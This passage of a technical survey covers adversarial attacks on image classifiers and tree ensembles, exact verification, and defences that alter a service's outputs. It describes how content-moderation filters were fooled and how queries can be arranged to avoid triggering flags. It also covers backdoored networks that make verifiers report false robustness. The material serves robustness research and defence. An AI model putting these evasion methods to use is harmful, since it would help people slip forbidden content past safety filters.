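The first version worked only on fully connected networks with about 10,000 units. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extended it to the layers that image classifiers normally use. Convolutions, average pooling, residual connections and batch normalisation are linear in a trained model. Max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several inputs, is linear as long as the same input stays the largest, so it only adds inequalities.

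The search has also changed and no longer uses DeepFool. The attack takes the few classes that the model ranks just below the correct one, finds the closest training image of each, and runs a binary search from that image towards x. An attacker without the training set would need other labelled images. From each starting point, the attack checks 400 or 500 regions around its best example so far, mostly on the side facing x. The sampled points are very close together. With the MNIST setting, half of them lie within 1.6% of the current perturbation's length. The attack skips any point whose on/off pattern has come up before.

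Most of the speed comes from a new solver. It works on the dual of the quadratic program, a related problem whose value never exceeds the length of the smallest change in the region. As soon as that value passes the length of the best change found so far, the attack can abandon the region. The solver also never writes out the list of inequalities, which for the largest network tested, with 2.88 million units and 3,072 input values, would have almost nine billion coefficients, or about 35 gigabytes in single precision. It needs only products of the coefficient matrix with vectors, and it computes each with one or two passes through the network. Croce and colleagues report that the whole scheme is more than a thousand times faster than the old one.

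The most striking result was on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist l∞ attacks. The table shows its robust accuracy under l2 attacks.

| l2 budget | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8% | 88.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 93.2% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 24.8% | 53.8% | 90.4% | 0.4% |

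A tester with only the first three attacks would have concluded that the network kept more than half of its accuracy at a budget of 2.0, when it had lost nearly all its accuracy. An earlier evaluation of the same network took the best result of 11 attacks for each image and still reported 35% accuracy at a budget of 1.5.

Other networks showed much smaller differences. For each one, Croce and colleagues measured how far each attack's robust accuracy was above the lowest that any attack reached. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, with the largest gap in brackets.

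| Images | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.1 (50.4) | 16.8 (61.2) | 31.4 (90.0) | 0.5 (5.0) |
| Traffic signs | 2.4 (12.6) | 1.7 (4.2) | 6.4 (11.4) | 0 (0) |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 (20.4) | 0.4 (1.8) | 8.1 (12.2) | 0.6 (1.4) |

On CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner was slightly better on average and the linear-region attack had the smaller worst case, but neither advantage is large enough to matter much. For 500 CIFAR-10 images on one GPU, the linear-region attack took 150 hours, Carlini–Wagner 55 hours, PGD 18 hours for each budget, and DeepFool less than a minute. On the network with 2.88 million units, the linear-region attack and PGD with 1,000 restarts were within three points of each other at every budget. The main reason to run the linear-region attack despite its slowness is that it had no disastrous failures on any of these networks,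 while every faster attack had at least one.

### Is this really gradient-free?

V is the Jacobian of the logits, so the row difference V_k − V_y is the gradient of a logit difference, which DeepFool and FAB compute by backpropagation. The 2019 version computes products with V by automatic differentiation, which is also used to compute gradients in training. Its solver is a form of gradient descent too, but on the dual problem instead of the model. An attacker who can run this attack could also run PGD on the margin.

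The attack uses the derivatives of the model's outputs as coefficients in a set of inequalities, which it then solves. It is gradient-free only in that it never moves the input along a gradient of those outputs. Because it solves inequalities instead, it has no step size to tune, and rescaling the logits doesn't affect the solution.

Both kinds of attack use the same derivatives, so the gap between 53.6% and 3.2% can't come from extra information about the logits. The linear-region attack starts at the decision boundary instead of near the original image, accounts for where each linear formula stops holding, and tries hundreds of regions from each start. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered most.

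The attack also needs more access than an ordinary gradient attack because its inequalities involve every hidden unit. A compiled file that backpropagates only from its outputs isn't enough. The model must be piecewise linear. The largest CIFAR-10 network divided each image by the standard deviation of its own pixels, which isn't linear, so Croce and colleagues had to replace that number with a constant before they could attack the network.

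### Exact search by mixed-integer programming

Random search can show that an adversarial example exists, but it can't prove that none exists. A mixed-integer program can do both. It is a linear or quadratic program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and here those variables record which units are on.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give a compact way to write a ReLU unit. Suppose the unit's input h must lie between l and u within the perturbation budget, with l negative and u positive. Let g be its output, and let s be a variable that can only be 0 or 1. The unit is then equivalent to

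g ≥ 0, g ≥ h, g ≤ u·s, g ≤ h − l(1 − s).

If s = 0, the first and third conditions force g to be 0. If s = 1, the second and fourth force g to equal h. The attacker adds the rest of the network, which is linear, and uses the solver to find either any misclassified input within the budget or the misclassified input closest to the original, with no limit on distance.

If l and u have the same sign, the unit can't switch within the budget, so it is stable and needs no 0/1 variable. In the small network, with an l∞ budget of 0.2, x₂ never reaches 0.25, so both units are stable. The problem is therefore linear, and the lowest possible margin is 3 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 2.2, which proves that no adversarial example exists.

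With a budget of 0.6, the second unit is unstable, so the solver has to check both cases. If the unit is off, x₂ is at most 0.25 and the margin is at least 3 × 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.95, so the solver can discard that case. If it is on, the margin falls to −0.45 at (0.4, 0.6), which is an adversarial example. In a larger network, this procedure, called branch and bound, fixes one unit at a time, computes a lower bound on the margin over the inputs that are still possible, and drops a branch once its bound is positive.

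*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this method's running time as exponential in the number of unstable units. The total number of units matters much less. Tjeng and colleagues needed an average of 46 seconds per image for an MNIST network with 48,064 units, of which about 312 were unstable. A network with only 500 units took 312 seconds, because about 298 of them were unstable and the solver couldn't rule out any wrong class in advance. Training also makes a large difference. Of two networks with 4,804 units each, the one trained to optimise a provable robustness bound had 121 unstable units and took 3.5 seconds, while the one trained on PGD examples had 546 and took 136 seconds.

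The next table shows the share of test images that each network misclassifies under some perturbation within its l∞ budget. PGD gives a lower bound on this share. The exact method gives lower and upper bounds, which are equal if the solver resolves every image.

| Network | Budget | PGD | Exact, lower | Exact, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% |
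| MNIST, 500 units | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84% | 50.20% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29% | 77.60% |

PGD's result was usually close, but at the largest budget it missed adversarial examples for nearly 10% of the images. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was most likely to fail when the nearest adversarial example was only just within the budget. The solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images for the residual network, which had 107,496 units. All the networks in the table had some form of certified training, though, which tends to leave few unstable units.

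### BaB-Attack: searching over patterns

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, list three reasons why an off-the-shelf solver is slow at this. It makes no use of the fact that the problem is a neural network, it can't benefit from the near misses that cheap attacks produce, and it runs on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Their BaB-Attack addresses all three, and searches over on/off patterns instead of images:

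1. Run PGD from many starting points and keep a pool of near misses, inputs that the model still classifies correctly but by a small margin.
2. Fix eight units in every possible way, which gives 256 subproblems. Compute a lower bound on the margin for each, all at once on a GPU, and discard those with a positive bound.
3. Pick some of the remaining subproblems at random, favouring the lowest bounds, and fix eight more units in each.
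4. From time to time, take a promising subproblem, also fix every unit on which all the near misses agree, and pass what remains to a mixed-integer solver.
5. Meanwhile, work from the other end. Take one near miss, keep its on/off pattern except for the units on which the pool disagrees, and let the solver choose those. Add the result to the pool.

Ordinary verifiers branch on the subproblem with the worst bound first, which produces a wide, shallow search. This suits a proof, which has to cover every case, but an attack needs only one complete pattern that works. BaB-Attack therefore goes deep quickly and gives up the guarantee of covering every branch. It still uses gradients, because PGD fills the pool and a gradient-based optimiser computes the bounds.

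Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack only on images that AutoAttack and two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, had failed to break. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had also failed to prove these images safe. The table shows how many of them each method broke. The mixed-integer solver and BaB-Attack each had an hour per image, and Square Attack had 7,000 queries and 20 restarts.

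| Network | l∞ budget | Hard images | Square Attack | Mixed-integer solver | BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 47 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 616 | 3 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 151 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 265 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 914 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 1,207 | 0 | 9 | 26 |

FAB, with 50 restarts, broke none of these images. On MNIST B, BaB-Attack's successful attacks took 167 seconds on average, compared with 2,210 seconds for the mixed-integer solver's. Most of the gain on that benchmark came from step 5. The attack broke 6 images when neither step 4 nor step 5 used the pool, 10 with only step 4's shortcut, and 31 with only step 5.

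BaB-Attack found adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, but for only 88 of the 3,200 hard images. The status of almost all the others stayed unknown. On MNIST B, the 32 new examples lower the measured robust accuracy by only 0.32 percentage points over the full test set of 10,000. AutoAttack gives nearly the same figure in a fraction of the time, so BaB-Attack is worth the extra time mainly for someone who needs an answer about a particular input.

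Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, search over patterns differently. They replace each unstable unit with looser linear conditions, which a linear program can handle but which allow outputs that no real ReLU would produce. They measure each unit's error as the smaller of g − h and g, where g − h is zero if the unit behaves as if it is on, and g is zero if it behaves as if it is off. If the errors add up to zero, the solution is a real adversarial example. DeepSoI, their method, changes one unit's assumed state at a time and usually keeps the change if the smallest achievable total error falls.

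They used it to improve on AutoAttack. Starting from the size of AutoAttack's perturbation, they repeatedly lowered the budget by 2% and searched again, for up to 30 minutes. They found a smaller perturbation in 53.3% of 120 MNIST test cases. The average reduction was 26.3%, and the largest was 58%. Because AutoAttack looks for any success within a fixed budget, this comparison is better evidence of how far its examples are from the minimum than of how often it fails.

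### Decision trees

A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree compares single input values with fixed thresholds until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. The total has no useful gradient, but an attacker who has the trees knows every threshold and leaf value, which are the equivalent of a ReLU network's weights. Choosing one leaf from each tree corresponds to choosing an on/off pattern in the network. The inputs that reach all the chosen leaves form a box, and the total is constant inside it.

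Suppose three trees vote, and the model answers class 1 if the total is positive:

| Tree | Condition | Output if true | Output if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ ≥ 0.4 | 2 | −2.5 |
| B | x₂ ≤ 0.3 | 1 | −1.5 |
| C | x₂ ≤ 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

At (1, 0) the total is 4. Lowering x₁ to just below 0.4 changes one leaf and brings the total to −0.5, at an l∞ distance of 0.6. Raising x₂ to just above 0.5 changes two leaves and also gives −0.5, at a distance of only 0.5.

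*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) describes an exact attack that finds the adversarial example closest to the original input. It writes the tree ensemble as a mixed-integer program whose variables are the nodes of the trees. The problem is NP-complete, and finding one example can take up to an hour.

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) describes a faster but inexact attack. It starts from an adversarial choice of leaves, looks at the valid choices that differ in one tree, moves to the adversarial one closest to the original input, and repeats. On an MNIST model with 200 trees for each of ten classes, it took 0.237 seconds per image, while the exact method took 375 seconds. Its l∞ changes were 2.07 times as large as the smallest possible changes.

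In the three-tree example, a search that starts from the answer at distance 0.6 and accepts only improvements stops there. Changing tree B's leaf as well leaves the distance at 0.6, and changing tree A's back makes the model right again. Tree C's leaf can't be changed on its own, because no input can satisfy tree B's condition while failing tree C's. A factor of two matters for testing, because a tester who relied on the fast attack alone could declare the model safe at budgets where it isn't.

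### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Later tools have kept the branch-and-bound method and improved the order of the search. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores each subproblem by how deep it is in the tree and how far its bound is below zero, since both make a real adversarial example more likely. The tool spends most of its time on the subproblems with the highest scores but still visits the others, so it can prove that no adversarial example exists when that is the case. On a total of 552 problems, it was up to 15.2 times faster than the verifiers it was compared with on MNIST and up to 24.7 times faster on CIFAR-10.

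An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs such tools on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN came first, and Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second. Several entrants first run an ordinary attack such as PGD and attempt a proof only if the attack fails. One tool, SobolBox, treats the network as a black box. It came twelfth, but it can't give sound proofs and entered fewer than half of the benchmarks, so its rank is weak evidence of how well it finds adversarial examples.

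The 2026 problems include CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The largest network is VGG-16, with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 input values. The tools had an average of 20 minutes for each of its 18 problems. The tools attempt networks of these sizes but may not solve every problem in a benchmark.

Parameter counts are also a poor guide to difficulty. The six networks in BaB-Attack's table have only about 50,000 to 215,000 parameters each, yet the attacks and the verifier together left 3,200 images unsettled. Zhang and colleagues also tried Tjeng and colleagues' residual CIFAR-10 network, which has far more parameters but had certified training, and left one image out of 10,000 unsettled. A complete answer is realistic at a small budget for a network with few unstable units, even a fairly large one. For a big vision model with ordinary or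 adversarial training, attacks remain the practical test.

Rounding errors can also affect exact results, because the closest adversarial example lies on the decision boundary, where the margin is zero and such an error can change the label. Ladner and colleagues therefore tightened the rules for 2026. An adversarial example must now stay within the budget exactly, and it counts as disproving another tool's "safe" verdict only if a fixed reference program reproduces the wrong output.

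A proof that no adversarial example exists is harder to check, because running the model on one input can't confirm it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this with networks that contain a hidden backdoor whose effect depends on numerical precision or the order of additions. MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, didn't detect the backdoors that depend on order and wrongly reported 97% robust accuracy.

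## Deployed models and defences that alter their outputs

Few outsiders can run an exact verifier on a deployed model, because companies that sell image recognition over the internet usually keep their weights and training recipes secret. They also decide how much of each output customers see. Ilyas and colleagues describe three commercial systems as they were in 2018. Clarifai's detector of unsuitable images returned a probability. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for at most ten of several thousand classes. The scores didn't add up to one, and Google didn't publish a list of the classes. Google Photos attached labels without scores.

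### Tests on commercial services

Bhagoji and colleagues fooled Clarifai's content-moderation model on 20 of 21 images (95.2%) with their gradient-estimation attack, using about 200 queries and roughly a minute per image. They knew nothing about the training data, and the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 steps on a 256-step scale. The model labelled a picture of a drug and a syringe "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After 197 queries, it labelled an altered version "safe" with a confidence of 0.67, although a person can still see the drugs. The team chose the 21 images, so 95.2% is a poor estimate of the success rate on other images.

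Ilyas and colleagues made Google Cloud Vision return a class they chose, in what they describe as the first targeted attack on that service. This was harder than attacking Clarifai because Google's service showed only some of its scores.

Both tests date from 2018 and cover the models that those companies ran then. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used the GCG attack, which uses gradients to pick positions to change and then tries several candidate changes. Trying more candidates at each step helped only a little, because gradients had already been used to find the positions that mattered.

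### Models on phones

An attacker who installs a phone app has a copy of any model stored in it, but the model's format may not support computing gradients. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, collected 173,905 Android apps and extracted 244 models in TensorFlow Lite, the most popular such format. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) explains that anyone can read the structure and weights from these files, but that the software doesn't give access to gradients.

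Existing tools converted only 16 of the 244 phone models into a format that supports differentiation. Many conversions failed because phone models store numbers as 8-bit integers or use operations that ordinary frameworks lack. Zhou and colleagues built REOM, a tool that works around these problems and converted 92.6% of the models. In most cases the converted model's outputs were almost identical to the original's. Earlier attacks had used adversarial examples made on a similar substitute model. Gradient attacks on the converted models raised the success rate from 10.23% to 89.03%, with changes to the inputs that were a hundred times smaller.

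Conversion weakens the case for gradient-free attacks on phones, because once it has worked, an attacker can run PGD on the margin, or FAB, without knowing the training loss. But Zhou and colleagues compared their attacks with attacks that use substitute models, not with attacks such as Square Attack that query the phone's own model. Phones are ideal for query attacks because the model's owner can't easily count queries or charge for them.

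A converted model also only approximates the original. An 8-bit model's outputs move in small jumps, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the conversion smooths out these jumps. Testers should therefore check every adversarial example on the original model. A gradient-free attack on the original is a useful second test because a bad conversion can't affect it. It is also an option for the roughly 18 models that REOM couldn't convert.

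*ModelObfuscator* proposes hiding the model's structure and weights inside the app. This would make conversion harder, but attackers could still use the model's outputs.

### Do real attackers work this way?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues object that criminals rarely use any of these methods. According to Eykholt and colleagues, Apruzzese's team examined a working detector of phishing pages and found only small traces of adversarial inputs, none made with a published attack. The phishers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) likewise reports that the team could not identify any attacker who computes gradients.

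*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see the gradients of these systems and aren't meant to query them, so the most practical attack is a simple change made without feedback from the system. The paper calls such changes "gradient-free", but they involve no search. The objection therefore applies to Square Attack and HopSkipJump, which rely on queries, as much as to PGD.

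Eykholt and colleagues add four incidents, most of them from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers found the weakness in three of them. One team discovered that an email security company put its spam model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned, which gave outsiders enough data to train a substitute model. The fourth, the only crime, was a tax fraud in China in 2018. Two people used a deepfake app and a modified phone to feed fake faces into a face-recognition system, a method closer to brute force than to any attack described so far.

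Eykholt and colleagues also criticise published attacks for assuming too much. In one such attack, a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from a detector. Even in the more realistic version, the employee needs to know roughly 30% of a week's accesses, or 24,749. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week.

These are good reasons to doubt that gradient attacks are common, but an auditor can't use them to judge how robust a model is. An auditor who tries only blurring and misspelling learns nothing about smaller changes, and criminals may change their methods when the simple ones stop working. Auditors also often have only a model's outputs, or a model with no useful gradient. The 2025 malware study answers the objection by assuming an attacker who runs a random search, following the same strategy as GCG but choosing candidate changes at random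 and keeping the best.

### AI agents as auditors

Auditing takes skills that many organisations lack. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested whether AI agents could audit models that diagnose breast cancer or predict deaths in intensive care. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and instructions with pseudocode, but no working code. It had to run FGSM, a label-only boundary test, a privacy attack and a check of the model's confidence, using at most 40 commands.

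Each agent audited each of the six models three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each got full marks on all 18 runs. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, got full marks on 11. The average cost per run was $0.67 for Claude, $0.44 for GPT-4.1 and $1.50 for GPT-4o.

Agents can evidently follow an audit recipe for very little money, but the recipe has weaknesses. Four of the six models are built from decision trees, which have no useful gradient, so FGSM takes its gradient from a logistic regression trained as a substitute. Two of the tree models got a perfect FGSM score. Eniolade points out that these two models may be robust, or the substitute may have given useless directions. Attacking the tree models directly, using only their outputs, would be a better test.

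The boundary test is weak too. It moves a patient's data towards the nearest patient of the opposite class, in up to 100 steps of 0.05, and counts the steps until the label changes. This measures the distance along one line, whereas the Boundary Attack searches for the closest point where the label changes. The logistic regression for breast cancer scored 0.974 out of 1 on this test and 0.004 against FGSM. FGSM changed each of the 30 features by 0.15, an l2 distance of 0.82. If the boundary test's steps are l2 lengths, it moved the data almost 5 units on average, in a direction that had little effect on the model's output.

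### Withholding and rounding scores

A service can make adversarial examples harder to find by changing the outputs it returns. If it leaves the top label of every input unchanged, though, every adversarial example still works.

The simplest defence is to return less information per query. The table shows targeted attacks by Ilyas and colleagues on their own copy of an ImageNet classifier. The last column gives the cost at Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries beyond the free allowance.

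| What the model returns | Success | Median queries | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

One attack on models that return only labels builds its own score by querying many randomly perturbed copies of an image and measuring how consistently the target class comes up. Newer label-only attacks need far fewer queries. RayS needs a few hundred to cause an untargeted misclassification, so withholding scores now protects mainly against targeted attacks. Withholding them also deprives honest users of all information about the model's confidence.

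Rounding the outputs hinders attacks less, but the evidence conflicts. Rounding to two decimals sharply reduced the success of Bhagoji and colleagues' attacks. Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, reduced the outputs to 8, 4 and 2 bits and found that ZOO and a faster successor succeeded as often as before.

That second result is hard to believe if the scores were simply rounded. Two bits allow only four scores, and ZOO changes one pixel value by 0.0001 at a time, so nearly every pair of queries would return identical scores, giving an estimated slope of zero. The quantisation probably preserved more information than rounding each probability would. Rounding mainly hinders attacks that take small steps, and it doesn't affect label-only attacks as long as the service still reports the right top label.

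### Adding noise

Noise also interferes most with attacks that take small steps. If a service adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the two-class model's probabilities, ZOO would have to repeat its pair of queries for x₁ at (1, 0) about 270,000 times to make the noise as small as the signal. Lowering x₁ by 0.8 reduces the probability by 0.31, a change large enough to detect with a single pair of queries.

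Noise disrupts targeted attacks more than untargeted ones, because targeted attacks often take the logarithm of a very small probability. On the ImageNet network that Aithal and Li used, classes other than the top one had an average probability of 0.0003, which is far smaller than noise of 0.01. The next table shows how often targeted attacks succeeded at different noise levels.

| Attack | Images | Sees | No noise | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
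|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | ImageNet | Scores | 100% | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| SimBA, pixels | ImageNet | Scores | 100% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GenAttack | CIFAR-10 | Scores | 98.8% | 22.0% | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| Sign-OPT | ImageNet | Labels | 100% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Sign-OPT | CIFAR-10 | Labels | 81% | 39% | 7% | 7% |

Aithal and Li calculate that noise of 0.01 would raise the number of queries to between 10⁶ and 10¹⁵. They assume that the attacker keeps using tiny steps, and none of the attacks they tested makes changes as large as Square Attack's. Javeri and colleagues tested Square Attack with an l∞ budget of 0.05, counting any wrong class as a success. They added much stronger noise, with a standard deviation of 1 on the logits, but within 1,000 queries the attack still caused the models to misclassify 64.1% of CIFAR-10 images and 83.5% of ImageNet images.

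Results for NES also vary between papers. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) reports 73% success on ImageNet with noise of 0.01, whereas Aithal and Li report 2%. Different goals or query limits might explain some of the gap, but a service shouldn't choose its noise level from either figure alone.

For honest users, the cost depends on how close the top two classes are. If their probabilities differ by δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, it reverses their order with probability

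Φ(−δ / (√2·σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.01, a gap of 0.05 leaves a risk of 0.02%, but a gap of 0.01 leaves a risk of 24%. The formula that Khan and colleagues print divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, which makes the risk look far too small at these noise levels. A service can restore the original top label after adding noise, as Aithal and Li did in their score-based tests. They didn't do so for Sign-OPT, so the noise hindered that attack by making the labels themselves unreliable.

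Noise doesn't remove adversarial examples. Khan and colleagues found that ZOO still failed against their noise defence even when the attack averaged up to 100 answers, but a gradient attack with access to the weights overcame the noise by averaging a few samples. They also say the defence doesn't stop adversarial examples made on another model.

### Scores that point the wrong way

A service can return deliberately misleading scores instead of adding noise. *Unifying Gradients to Improve Real-World Robustness for Deep Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that makes different images appear to have the same gradient. An attacker who follows that gradient gets a perturbation designed for images in general, which is weaker than one fitted to a particular image.

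UniG multiplies the values entering the network's last layer by numbers close to 1. It adjusts these numbers for every new batch of images to make the images' gradients more alike. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2,500 queries per image, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Defence | No attack | Square | SimBA | SignHunter | NES | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 10.1% | 25.9% |
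| Random noise | 91.1% | 51.2% | 63.1% | 52.0% | 69.3% | 58.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 67.3% | 71.4% | 64.4% | 79.5% | 74.3% |
| UniG | 94.3% | 77.8% | 86.4% | 68.8% | 67.9% | 75.9% |

UniG protected better than adversarial training against every attack except NES, and it avoided the seven-point loss of accuracy on unattacked images that adversarial training caused. It also changed the logits much less and added little computation. However, an honest user's scores depend partly on the other images in the batch. When a service receives a single image, UniG adds ten training images to make up a batch. In this case, accuracy after 100 queries of Square Attack was 72.2%, compared with 81.9% for large batches.

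Unlike adversarial training, which changes the model, UniG mostly hides the model's weaknesses. Wu and colleagues showed this by training a substitute on the defended model's outputs and attacking the substitute. The attack reduced accuracy to 50.3% with UniG and to 22.0% without it. They did not test an attacker who knows the weights and the defence and could therefore leave out the extra multiplication.

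Javeri and colleagues proposed a more direct method in 2026, called gradient confusion. Let f be the probability of the top class minus that of the second, which many score-based attacks try to lower. For each query, the service does the following:

1. Compute the true gradient of f, using the Jacobian of the logits.
2. Look for altered probabilities whose own version of f appears to slope in a different direction, ideally the opposite one.
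3. Keep the total change to the probabilities within a set limit.
4. If the top label has changed, swap the two scores involved to restore it.

Suppose the true gradient is (3, −1) but the altered scores imply a gradient of (1, −3), which is 53° away. Lowering both inputs equally reduces the true objective, but the objective computed from the altered scores rises, so a random search would reject this useful change.

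If θ is the angle between the two gradients, a small random step gets the wrong verdict with probability θ/π. Javeri and colleagues' theorem extends this to larger steps by subtracting a correction:

P(wrong decision) ≥ (1 − q)² · [θ/π − (μd/√(2π)) · (L/‖∇f‖ + L′/‖∇f′‖)].

Here f′ is the version of f that the attacker sees, q is the probability that the service returns its true output for a query (zero in practice), μ is the step size and d is the number of input values. L and L′ are upper bounds on how fast the two gradients can change. For a 224×224 colour image, d/√(2π) is about 60,000. Unless the steps are tiny or the gradients are almost constant, the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

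A second theorem, on gradient estimation, gives an upper limit on how much of the true gradient can remain after a number of steps. The defence loosens this limit if the two gradients are more than 90° apart, but a looser upper limit doesn't prove that the attack is slower. The average angles on ten ImageNet images were also all below 90°, from 24.5° to 84.4°. At 50°, a search wrongly accepts or rejects about 28% of small random steps, which slows it without stopping it.

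The experiments are better evidence than the theorems. The table shows how often attacks succeeded within 1,000 queries at an l∞ budget of 0.05. Random scaling multiplies the logits by a random number, and AAA alters the scores so that they locally slope the wrong way.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Logit noise | Random scaling | AAA | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square | 99.4% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
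| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SignHunter | 99.0% | 38.8% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Bandits | 98.0% | 47.7% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Bandits | 87.1% | 76.0% | 47.8% | 37.9% | 35.7% |

Gradient confusion was usually the best defence on these two networks, but not on the vision transformer, where Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images against gradient confusion and 26.7% against AAA. Javeri and colleagues also tried two attacks adapted to such defences on the transformer. These succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images, less than ordinary Square Attack, so they were probably not the strongest test. One of them averages the answers to repeated queries, which can't help when the same input always gets the same answer.

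Label-only attacks are a more serious problem, because gradient confusion never changes the top label. RayS typically needs only a few hundred queries on an undefended ImageNet network, and it would get the same labels from a defended one. An attacker facing gradient confusion may therefore do better by ignoring the scores.

The defence substantially distorts the scores, which harms honest users who rely on them. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities summed to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.26 for logit noise. A sum of 0.58 means that 29 percentage points of probability moved from some classes to others. The average exceeds the defence's limit of 0.5, perhaps because the service rescales the scores and repairs the label afterwards. A hospital that sends uncertain cases to a doctor could no longer rely on the model's confidence to identify them. The defence also makes each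 answer about 15% slower.

### Limiting and watching queries

A query limit hinders every output-only attack, whether it uses scores or labels. It hinders targeted label-only attacks most, since they need the most queries, but doesn't affect adversarial examples made entirely on another model. Attackers who have a suitable second model also need fewer queries, as SQBA's results with 100 queries showed. Among honest users, a limit mainly affects those with large workloads.

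A service can also look for long runs of nearly identical images, which attacks send and ordinary customers seldom do. Eykholt and colleagues simulated 100 Square Attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 100 on an adversarially trained one, comparing each query with the previous 50. They tried three detectors, one that measured l∞ distance and two that compared short fingerprints of the images. Depending on the detector, 17 to 34 of the attacks on the ordinary network caused an error before they were detected, as did 8 to 24 of those on the adversarially trained network.

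Without a detector, the attack succeeded every time, after an average of 63 queries on the ordinary network and 72 on the adversarially trained one. The second result is suspicious because, in a separate test with a budget of 8/255, Square Attack lowered that network's accuracy only from 82.6% to 81.3%. The simulated attacks probably let changes build up beyond the budget. The simulation is therefore better evidence that attacks can be detected than of how often they succeed. Eykholt and colleagues ran PGD through the same detectors, but an attacker who has the weights can run PGD on a private copy without querying the service.

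Detection leaves the scores intact, so it does not affect most users. However, people who send many similar images for good reasons, such as frames of a video, may trigger false alarms. A service with many customers also has to store and compare far more queries. Like the other defences here, detection does not remove the model's adversarial examples, and researchers have already defeated it.

### Why some queries cost more than others

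Most of the results so far count every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that this is wrong for systems that filter harmful content. Such a system may slow down or suspend the sender's account when it flags an image, but not when it accepts one.

Someone trying to get a forbidden image past a filter starts with an image that the filter flags. Square Attack also starts there and stops at its first success, so the filter flags every query before the last one. An attack that averages 73 queries would trigger about 72 flags. HopSkipJump works from the side of the boundary that the filter accepts, but its test points fall on both sides, so the filter flags roughly half of them.

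An attacker can reduce the number of flags by sending more queries. Suppose class 1 is forbidden in the two-class model. The service would flag about half of the ten queries in the binary search between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Moving from the permitted end in steps of a thousandth of the segment takes about 250 queries, but only the last one triggers a flag.

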